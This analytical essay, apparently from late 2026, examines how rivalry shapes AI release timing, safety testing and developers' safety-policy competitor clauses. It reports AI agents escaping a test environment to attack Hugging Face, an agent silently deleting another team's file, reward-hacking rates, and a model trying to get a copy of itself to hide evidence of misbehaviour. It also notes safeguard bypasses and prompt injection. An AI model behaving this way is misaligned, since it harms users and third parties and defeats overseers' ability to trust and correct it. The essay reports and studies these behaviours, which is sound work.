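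Real release dates are more regular than random ones, which can make lasting clusters more likely. Suppose four developers each release every 50 days, on schedules that started at unrelated times. All four launches fit within 25 days if one comes first and the other three follow within 25 days of it. Each of those three has a one in two chance of doing so, so the chance that all three do is one in eight. Any of the four developers could be first, so the total chance is 4 × 1/8, or one half. In half of such industries, all four companies would launch within the same 25 days in every cycle, without knowing each other's plans.

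These numbers depend on the 50-day assumption, which fits OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 better than Google or xAI. If two of the four released only every 100 days, the 14 per cent would fall to about 7. Even so, a crowded month is weak evidence that developers react to each other's releases. They might also react by spreading launches out, as when a small company avoids a bigger rival's launch week so as not to be overshadowed.

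Better evidence would come from comparing the release date a developer planned before a rival's launch with the date it actually chose, but outsiders almost never know the planned date.

### A model that predicts clusters

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint from March, treats the November cluster as a striking confirmation of a mathematical model. Two firms each develop an AI system that improves with time, quickly at first and then more slowly. Whoever releases first takes a share α of the market, which is more than half, and the other gets the rest. A firm that releases at time t earns

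profit = e⁻ʳᵗ × q(t) × its market share,

where q(t) is the quality of the system and r is a discount rate that makes later profits worth less.

Qi's main example has α = 0.7, r = 0.1 and quality q(t) = 1 − e⁻ᵗ, with time in arbitrary units. A firm with no rival would wait until t = 2.40, when quality is 91 per cent of the best possible. With a rival, each firm worries about coming second. Going first earns exactly as much as letting the other go first and releasing later at t = 0.38, when quality is only 32 per cent. Qi concludes that both firms release then, and predicts that real launches will come in clusters.

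These payoffs imply one early launch and one much later launch, not the predicted cluster. If both firms release at 0.38, they split the market and each earns about 0.15. A firm that lets its rival go first and waits until 2.40 earns about 0.21, because its better system more than makes up for its smaller share. Releasing together is therefore not a Nash equilibrium. Qi's own calculation of the 0.38 assumes that the follower waits.

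Qi counts four models released within six days, but the launches spanned twelve days because OpenAI launched one of them, GPT-5.1, on 12 November, before any of the others.

In the model, a follower also has no reason to hurry, because the order of release permanently fixes each firm's market share. OpenAI hurried because customers could leave, and it might lose more of them every week it had a weaker model. Customers can leave more easily than Qi assumes. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes companies avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they can switch.

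Qi captures how the fear of being beaten can bring a launch forward before any rival has moved, which the episode of late 2025 cannot show. This can still be parametric adjustment. But if every developer always rushed for this reason, no single launch date would look unusual.

### Other reasons for faster or shifted releases

AI may be speeding up AI research, which would tend to make developers release more often whatever their rivals do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, examined internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. This speed-up cannot explain why the gaps between releases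 halved between 2024 and 2025, because that happened during METR's slower baseline period.

Computing power is a more plausible cause for those earlier years. In *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), OpenAI credits its partnership with Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia with helping it bring new models to market more quickly, but does not say how much time this saved.

Developers' need for money also matters, but it is hard to separate from rivalry. Goldman reports that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion when Altman declared the code red. By spring 2026, according to Axios, he and his finance chief reportedly disagreed about when to go public. By July, Anthropic was meeting investors about its own listing. A company about to raise money has a reason to show off a strong model, and investors judge a model's strength largely by comparing it with rival models. The need for financing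 therefore probably makes developers react more strongly to one another.

In mid-2026 the US government changed release dates directly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the government barred non-US citizens from using it, reportedly after Amazon found a way around the model's safeguards against searching for security flaws. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes both cases.

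OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, the same week that Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. OpenAI had announced its model two weeks earlier and was waiting for the government, so the close dates, which resemble those of November's launches, are not good evidence that it was responding to its rivals. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 also make release intervals harder to define, because Fable 5 was taken off sale and then put back, and GPT-5.6 has two plausible release dates.

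### Which rivals developers choose to match

A developer can also react through its capability target, by choosing which rival's model to match and on which tests. It has a lot of freedom in both choices.

Altman raised the alarm over Google, but much of the GPT-5.2 launch focused on business customers, among whom Anthropic was the stronger rival. OpenAI put GDPval at the top of its results. GDPval is its own benchmark of professional tasks in 44 occupations, such as making spreadsheets and presentations. Kahn reports that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat human experts 70.9 per cent of the time, against 59.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. However, *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 only tied with Gemini 3 Pro at 62 on an index of coding tests from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, with Opus 4.5 at 60.

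By the middle of December, all four companies in the episode had launched a model that was the best at something on the day it came out. xAI stressed human preference votes and a test of emotional intelligence, Google stressed leaderboards, and Anthropic was ahead in coding.

Musk chose a more modest target for Grok 4.5 in July 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him calling it "an Opus-class model" that was faster and cheaper. Opus was no longer Anthropic's strongest public line, because Fable 5 had come out a month earlier and completed about twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 on a test of real freelance work. A follower can aim to match the second-best model at a lower price, and many customers will be happy with that.

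How far such followers trail depends on the test. In July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 were comparable to versions of Claude and GPT from earlier that year, which put them "just months behind the frontier". Yet Grok 4.5 was already second on one coding benchmark. Meta later released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, but in November Artificial Analysis scored it at 44 on its general Intelligence Index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. This gap cannot be converted directly into months, because scores do not rise at a steady rate. In December, the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, were still some months behind the leaders.

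Similar scores also don't prove that developers are trying to match each other, because researchers take their knowledge with them when they change companies. Goldman reports that dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left for Meta and for Thinking Machines, a startup run by a former OpenAI executive. Developers may also match a rival deliberately by copying its model. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's abilities through almost 29 million exchanges with it.

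### Stronger models that nobody outside can use

A release date is when a company chose to sell a model, and the company may have had the model long before then. Users were unknowingly talking to Grok 4.1 more than two weeks before xAI announced it. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it was already giving trusted organisations Claude Mythos, the same model without the safeguards. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests.

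The public gap between leaders and followers may be smaller than the real one, because a company that catches up with the best model on sale might still be well behind the model the leader uses for its own research. Rivals cannot easily tell how large the real gap is, so they are likely to react to public launches and to rumours about unreleased models.

Unreleased models also help explain how a developer can respond so fast. Simo told Axios that OpenAI works on several versions at a time. In the three weeks after a rival's launch, such a company can choose which unfinished model to release early and how much more work to do on it first, though it cannot build a new one in that time.

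## Does competition make developers cut safety work?

A developer that brings a launch forward usually has less time to test the model. People who say that competition erodes safety may mean that companies do less testing, spend less on safety, publish less about it, or release models that behave worse. One of these can happen without the others. For example, a company could publish a long report on a model it tested for only a week, or release a model that deletes users' files after months of testing.

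### Time for testing

The best-known evidence of a cut in safety work is the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (11 April 2025). According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had just days to assess its latest models. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model released five days after the article, compared with up to six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

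One of the newspaper's sources said testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into that period, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. Testers using the same methods for a few days would have missed them. Testers in 2025 knew better what to look for, partly because of GPT-4, but experience helps less with a danger no earlier model posed.

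The sources also complained about how OpenAI tested its models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had promised to check whether people could adapt its models for purposes such as making biological weapons. This involves fine-tuning a model, or training it further on specialised data, to see what a determined misuser could do with it. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI also ran some tests on checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model, and a former technical employee called that bad practice.

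OpenAI replied that automated tests had sped up its work and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no agreed standard requires fine-tuning tests, and that it follows best practice and discloses what it does.

Automation could well explain why OpenAI's own staff needed less time. It is a weaker explanation for outside groups, which have to build and run their own tests, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI skipped fine-tuning on its newer models.

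The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the change, though. Six months of testing before a March 2023 release would have begun around September 2022, before ChatGPT was released and rivals began competing with it. GPT-4 was also a big advance on earlier models, whereas o3 was one of seven major models that OpenAI released in 2025, and smaller advances may each need less testing. Even so, a week of testing for each of the seven would total seven weeks, against about twenty-six for GPT-4 alone.

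Later reports do not show a steady decline in outside evaluators' access. METR's notes on its evaluations give a rough history for one outside group. METR got an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February 2025. In April it said it had tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini "in a relatively short time" and only with simple supporting software, so better results were probably possible (TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). In August METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said OpenAI had given outside evaluators much more access than usual to GPT-5, which made a more meaningful evaluation possible, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*.

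Complaints about pre-release testing returned in 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, could not check whether the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 worked. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that they did. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits.

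Testers depend on the companies for access, which may make them reluctant to complain. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies share their private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of OpenAI's summer model, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on non-public information.

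Time before release is also a poor measure of safety if the danger starts earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before launch. Longer testing at that point would help protect customers but not people at risk from a model still in development.

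### Money and computing power

It is harder to find out what companies spend on safety. The Financial Times' sources said that OpenAI was devoting less time and fewer resources to testing, but the accounts of their claims give no figures for the resources. Developers rarely publish their safety spending, and even if it rose every year, it could still be a shrinking share of a company's budget.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024. He said the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Leike was describing competition between safety research and products within OpenAI, which could happen even if the company had no rivals. Rivals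 may have made it worse, since a company that fears losing customers has more reason to use its chips for its products.

Testing can also shrink without anyone cutting its budget. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, which evaluates models for clients. He told Axios that one client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody had yet published. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy knowledge of such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier developer dismissed the problem and told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

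As models improve, cheap tests become less informative, so a developer has to spend more to learn as much about each new model as it did about the last. If competition shortens the gap between releases, the developer also has to pay for testing more often. A developer that spends the same amount on testing each model could therefore know less and less about what it releases.

### Safety reports at launch

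When developers release an important model, they usually publish a report, called a system card or model card, that describes the tests they ran and the dangers they found. These reports are the easiest kind of safety work for outsiders to check, because anyone can see whether one exists.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would be no separate card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Two days later, OpenAI published a card for o3, its stronger model, which was consistent with that explanation. But the explanation also shows how much freedom a company has when it decides for itself which models need a report.

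Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card until mid-April. It said it had already tested the model for safety and called the first version "experimental", though that label made little difference to people using the model during those weeks.

A report can also appear on time but cover less than it used to. The week it launched GPT-4.1, OpenAI revised its safety framework and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

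A California law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish transparency reports when they release new models. In 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken this law by releasing Grok 4.5 without them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. The newsletter includes no reply from SpaceXAI and mentions no ruling. The allegation concerns publication, so even if it is correct, SpaceXAI may have tested the model thoroughly.

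OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public in the same week. By then METR had published its evaluation, and AISI had needed only hours to find ways around the model's cyberattack safeguards that worked on many kinds of request. OpenAI says it fixed the problem before the public launch. OpenAI and SpaceXAI were competing for many of the same customers, yet outsiders knew far more about the risks of GPT-5.6 than about those of SpaceXAI's model. Competitive pressure alone can't explain that difference, though SpaceXAI, which was further behind, may have felt the pressure more.

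### How the released models behave

In December 2026, the startup Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of its own safety tests. The tracker includes a measure of reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that earns a good score or appears to finish a task without doing it properly. The test puts AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) through 25 ordinary work scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

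The table gives rates that Gray Swan and Faisal report for nine of the twenty models.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
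| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. If developers had copied one another's cuts to safety work until they all reached the same low standard, their models should cheat about equally often. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that compete most intensely with each other, made all seven of the models that cheated least.

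This is good evidence against a common low standard for cheating, but cheating is also where we should least expect one. A customer whose agent deletes the wrong file will notice, so a developer gains by fixing the problem whatever its rivals do. Safeguards against biological misuse are different because they mostly protect people who aren't customers. In Gray Swan's test of these safeguards, a single attempt to get past them succeeded 2.9 per cent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten would succeed about 25 per cent of the time with Astra and 47 per cent with Neon. Faisal reports that Gray Swan found these safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

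The spread also doesn't rule out a race to the bottom. Every company in the table could be doing less safety work than the companies would have chosen together, with some falling much further short than others. Settling the question would require figures from several years, and the tracker is too new to have them.

Google made both the model with the highest rate in the table and one with a rate of 8.0 per cent, a gap of 55 points, while the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are only about 7 points apart. The table is therefore not a ranking of how hard each company tries. Flash is Google's line of smaller, faster models, and the Gemini 4 models are newer, so the gap between Google's models probably has more to do with their age and type than with any change in how much the company cares.

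Developers also put their effort into different problems. Google did best on another Gray Swan test, which covers prompt injection. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user. Across 15 different attacks, the chance that at least one succeeded was 2.3 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report.

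Some of the differences in the table are too small to mean much. Faisal's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, which almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's rate. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

Other testers, using different tasks, have ranked the models differently. In June 2026 METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. AISI ran each of several models 475 times on cybersecurity tasks and found that the older GPT-5.4 cheated slightly more than Sol, at 14.1 per cent against 12.6, with GPT-5.5 at 11.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 9.1 (The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). With 475 runs, chance alone could move each figure by about three points, so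 the three OpenAI models are hard to tell apart. The true rates may be higher, because AISI used an automated monitor to count the cases and it may have missed some (AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*).

AISI also concluded that how much a model cheats depends heavily on the techniques its developer used to train it, not just on its ability, The Decoder reports. So a company could work hard on safety and still choose a training method that happens to reward shortcuts, while another could get a low cheating rate partly by luck.

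A low rate may even be a bad sign. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR said it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they could have learned to hide them. OpenAI had told METR of cases in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR made these comments months before GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8 per cent. Astra may be better behaved, but Gray Swan's figure can't show whether it acts the same way when it does not suspect a test.

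Cheating by models also makes testing slower. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. When METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, it got 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400. METR did not trust any of these figures. Several testers say they are getting less time to test, although results like these take longer to sort out.

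### Did rivalry cause the changes?

According to The Decoder, the people who told the Financial Times about shorter tests said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. They were in a good position to know how long they had for testing, but not necessarily why the time was short, since executives set launch dates. One of them also said that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." A company with no competitors might hurry to meet demand too.

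Several explanations therefore fit the same cut, but they predict different details. If automation made testing quicker, testers should find as many problems in less time, and developers should still run the slow tests that need human experts. If developers have learned which tests matter, they should drop the ones that rarely reveal problems and keep plenty of time for new kinds of danger. If they are under pressure from rivals, they are more likely to cut the tests that take longest, useful or not, and to cut most when a competitor is about to launch.

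On this reasoning, the absence of fine-tuning tests is more consistent with rivalry than with automation, because the tests need specialised data and outside experts. Cost could also explain their absence, and OpenAI would say that there is no agreement that the tests are necessary.

The changes in METR's access do not fit easily with the idea that competition simply reduces safety work. OpenAI gave outside evaluators much more access to GPT-5 in August 2025 than to o3 in April, though few would argue that competition had eased in those four months. OpenAI may have been embarrassed by bad publicity in April, or it may have treated GPT-5 as a special case because it had promoted the model for so long. A developer can therefore give testers more time even while competition remains intense.

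The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 comes closer to showing that competition affects safety work. Windows Central recounts a report that OpenAI sent invitations to the launch party before its safety team had run the tests. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. OpenAI said at the time that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It presented the model on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. If OpenAI chose that date to get ahead of Google, as many people assumed, then competition set the deadline for testing. But OpenAI has not said so, and companies without close rivals also schedule launches before their products are ready.

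The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. This conclusion is about incentives and leaves open how much testing any company has cut because of a rival. The report also notes that most risk management is still voluntary and that there is limited evidence of how well these measures work in practice. This makes the effect of competition harder to judge, because a developer that drops a voluntary test may be giving up real protection or very little.

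Internal schedules would answer much of this question, because they would show how much testing a developer had planned before a rival's launch. Outsiders rarely see them, but that may change. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of AI developers, according to the Center for AI Safety. An auditor who compared the original schedules with the final test results could find out which tests a company dropped, and when.

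## What do safety policies say a developer will do if a rival does less?

Most frontier developers have published a safety framework, and several of these frameworks cover what the company may do if a competitor is less careful. Such a clause is a written reaction rule that outsiders can read before any rival has moved, whereas they usually have to guess at a company's motives afterwards. But companies can rewrite these documents when they like, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so.

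### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model has High capability in one of these areas if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical capability if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development.

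The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a section on what happens if a rival doesn't take the same care. In the post announcing it, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the situation has changed. It must also publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The framework adds that OpenAI will share information to show that it meets this last condition.

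The framework's wording is slightly broader than the post's, since a rival that has developed such a system without releasing it can also trigger the clause. The adjustment applies only to the capability area concerned, so a rival's carelessness in biology gives OpenAI no grounds for relaxing its cybersecurity safeguards.

Fortune (2025) correctly reported that OpenAI had loosened its rules, having previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk". The article said OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, but it left out the conditions. For example, a similar model with good safeguards would not trigger the clause.

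The argument for the clause is that people who want to misuse AI will look for the least protected model. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unguarded system, OpenAI's safeguards will prevent few attacks and will mostly annoy legitimate users. This argument is reasonable for misuse but poor for harm that a model causes by itself. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and lax safeguards at a competitor would not have made that attack less likely or less harmful. OpenAI's framework distinguishes safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions), but the competitor clause covers both.

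The conditions also vary in how much they restrain OpenAI. A rival's safeguards are hard to confirm unless its model is open-weight, in which case anyone who downloads it can remove them. OpenAI began treating some of its models as High in biology in 2025, and the best open-weight models trail the leaders by only months, so a rival has probably already met the trigger. But the clause says only that OpenAI "could" adjust, which leaves the choice to the company.

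OpenAI also judges for itself whether the overall risk has risen. An internal group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is easier to check, but it sets no minimum, because the rival could have almost no safeguards.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without meeting these conditions. When the internal group decides whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A competitor's release could therefore lead the group to judge existing safeguards sufficient without OpenAI adjusting any requirement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which might reveal when this happens.

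One part of the framework does resist competitive pressure. To judge how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Rivals' later releases don't change that baseline, so a model can't drop below the High threshold just because others have caught up.

### Whether OpenAI has used it

The clause requires OpenAI to announce any adjustment. OpenAI has announced none, so it has either never used the clause or broken its own rule.

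Astra, the first model OpenAI judged to be Critical, was a major test of the framework. In August 2026 the company found that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and it slowed some of its training. When it released the model, OpenAI said it had "significantly strengthened our protections" against harmful cyber actions. It made its safeguards stricter while its main rival saw no need to pause, even though the competitor clause would have permitted it to loosen them.

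That month OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that most of the document dated back to 2023, when many of the dangers in it were still theoretical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the new version would bring together safeguards for training and for release, and did not mention the competitor clause. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still judged the model by the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. The clause was therefore still in force two weeks after OpenAI promised the rewrite. The company has not said it will drop the clause, and the framework's age would not be a reason to, since the clause dates from 2025.

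### Anthropic stops promising to act alone

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was stricter on paper. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, the first version of the policy, in 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

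On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy with one that no longer commits it to pause. According to Semafor, one executive told Time magazine that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company should not be "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives the fuller reasoning. It describes a collective action problem, in which the risk to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if one developer paused while the others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

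Anthropic's policy now has one set of standards for what the company plans to do whatever other companies do, and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. For AI that helps people with basic scientific training make known biological weapons, the two are nearly the same. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, and expects to meet the standard it sets out for the industry.

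For more dangerous systems, Anthropic recommends much stronger protections for the industry than it says it would adopt itself. If AI could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more kinds of request. Its recommendation for the industry is that even a well-funded team should be unlikely to get catastrophic help from a model or to steal it, which would probably require security that could withstand most operations by the world's leading state hackers. Developers bound by credible common rules would need less security because they would need less protection from one another.

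Some of Anthropic's commitments also depend on what its competitors do. It will aim to follow its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Time reported that under the February version of its safety policy, Anthropic would also match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and would delay development if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

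This last promise could easily fail. Anthropic and OpenAI both have stronger models than the ones they sell, so neither can be sure which of them is ahead. If each company thinks the other is ahead, neither has to delay, even if both believe the risk is high.

Critics objected that the old policy had been clear and unconditional. If Anthropic had meant to follow it only as long as others adopted equivalent policies, they argued, it could have said so in 2023. They held that a safety commitment matters most when it is hard to keep, and that competition is the most predictable source of that difficulty. In their view, a company that drops its commitment because of competition shows others that their own commitments are unlikely to withstand it either.

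A footnote in the 2025 version of Anthropic's old policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, since Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This exception was close to OpenAI's clause, so the critics overstate how unconditional the old policy was.

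But the change was still large. The old rule let Anthropic relax only for a specific reason, and only after a rival had crossed the line. Anthropic now takes on the stricter standard only if it is confident in its rivals, so a lack of information about them favours doing less. The goals in its safety plans are also "not hard commitments", though it promises to grade its progress on them publicly. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate". A company can pause without a policy that says so, and both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their work later that year.

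### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind had already taken a position similar to Anthropic's in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It reasoned that some protections do little good unless everyone adopts them, and described these as recommendations for the whole industry. It also said that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, Google listed no conditions, so its wording leaves it more discretion.

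Meta's 2025 framework has no explicit competitor clause, but its commitments may still depend on what rivals release. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if the company could not reduce the risk. If a competitor's model already enabled the same attack, that rule might not apply to Meta's model. OpenAI avoids this problem by using the tools of 2021 as its point of comparison.

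xAI published a policy in August 2025 with numerical limits. For example, a model had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK, and to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. Such limits don't change when a rival does less. However, a model that lies 49 per cent of the time would pass, and a strict standard that slides might still protect people better than a fixed one this low.

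### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter set a very different rule. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. The details would vary, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

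The Charter promise applies to a careful rival that is ahead and the 2025 clause to a careless one, so both can be in force at once. OpenAI kept the Charter on its website through 2025 and has never announced that a competitor met the condition. But OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is value-aligned and how close that rival is to AGI, and a company can always doubt one or the other. The promise is also hard to reconcile with Altman's remark about not letting any competitor get oxygen. It may still formally stand, but OpenAI's conduct towards Google and Anthropic shows no sign of it.

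### Three developers and a sliding standard

Suppose developers A, B and C score 100, 100 and 40 on a scale of safeguards. A and B have a clause like OpenAI's, which lets them relax their safeguards as long as they stay more protective than their least careful rival. A keeps a margin of 10 points above that rival, and B keeps a margin of 20. C has no policy. Safeguards cost money and slow down releases, so A and B relax theirs as far as their clauses allow.

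| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| A and B relax | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| C cuts to 25 | 35 | 45 | 25 |

A and B settle at 50 and 60 after one move each. A has no reason to go lower when B relaxes, because C is still the least careful. Then C cuts its safeguards by 15 points, and A and B each do the same. C's decision has removed 45 points of protection across the industry, though A and B stayed more careful than C throughout.

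It gets worse if C reacts too. Suppose C sells itself as the least restrictive option and wants to stay 30 points below its closest rival. When A and B reach 50 and 60, C drops to 20. They follow to 30 and 40, so C drops to 0, and they end at 10 and 20. A and B keep their margins at every step, but C wants a gap 20 points larger than A's margin, so each round lowers everyone by 20 points until C reaches 0.

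OpenAI's condition about overall risk could stop this slide, depending on how A and B measure risk. If the danger depends only on the weakest safeguards, because attackers will always find them, A's first cut from 100 to 50 adds no danger, since the weakest level is still 40. If each company's shortfall from 100 adds its own danger, as with models that misbehave by themselves, A's cut raises the total shortfall from 60 to 110, and B's cut raises it to 150. Those increases are too large to call minor. So the condition offers protection only if companies apply it separately to misuse and to the misbehaviour of their own models.

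The clause can also lead developers to strengthen their safeguards. If C raised its safeguards to 90, A and B could no longer justify relaxing theirs and would have to raise them above 90, but nothing in the example gives C a reason to do this.

Suppose instead that B has Anthropic's type of rule, under which it follows a plan at 70 whatever the others do and goes up to 100 only if it is confident that they will too. B then stays at 70 through all of C's cuts, which makes it a much better influence on the others than A. But it never returns to 100 while C is at 40, and if all three had such rules, each might wait at its own lower level for the others to go up first.

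### Which laws set a floor

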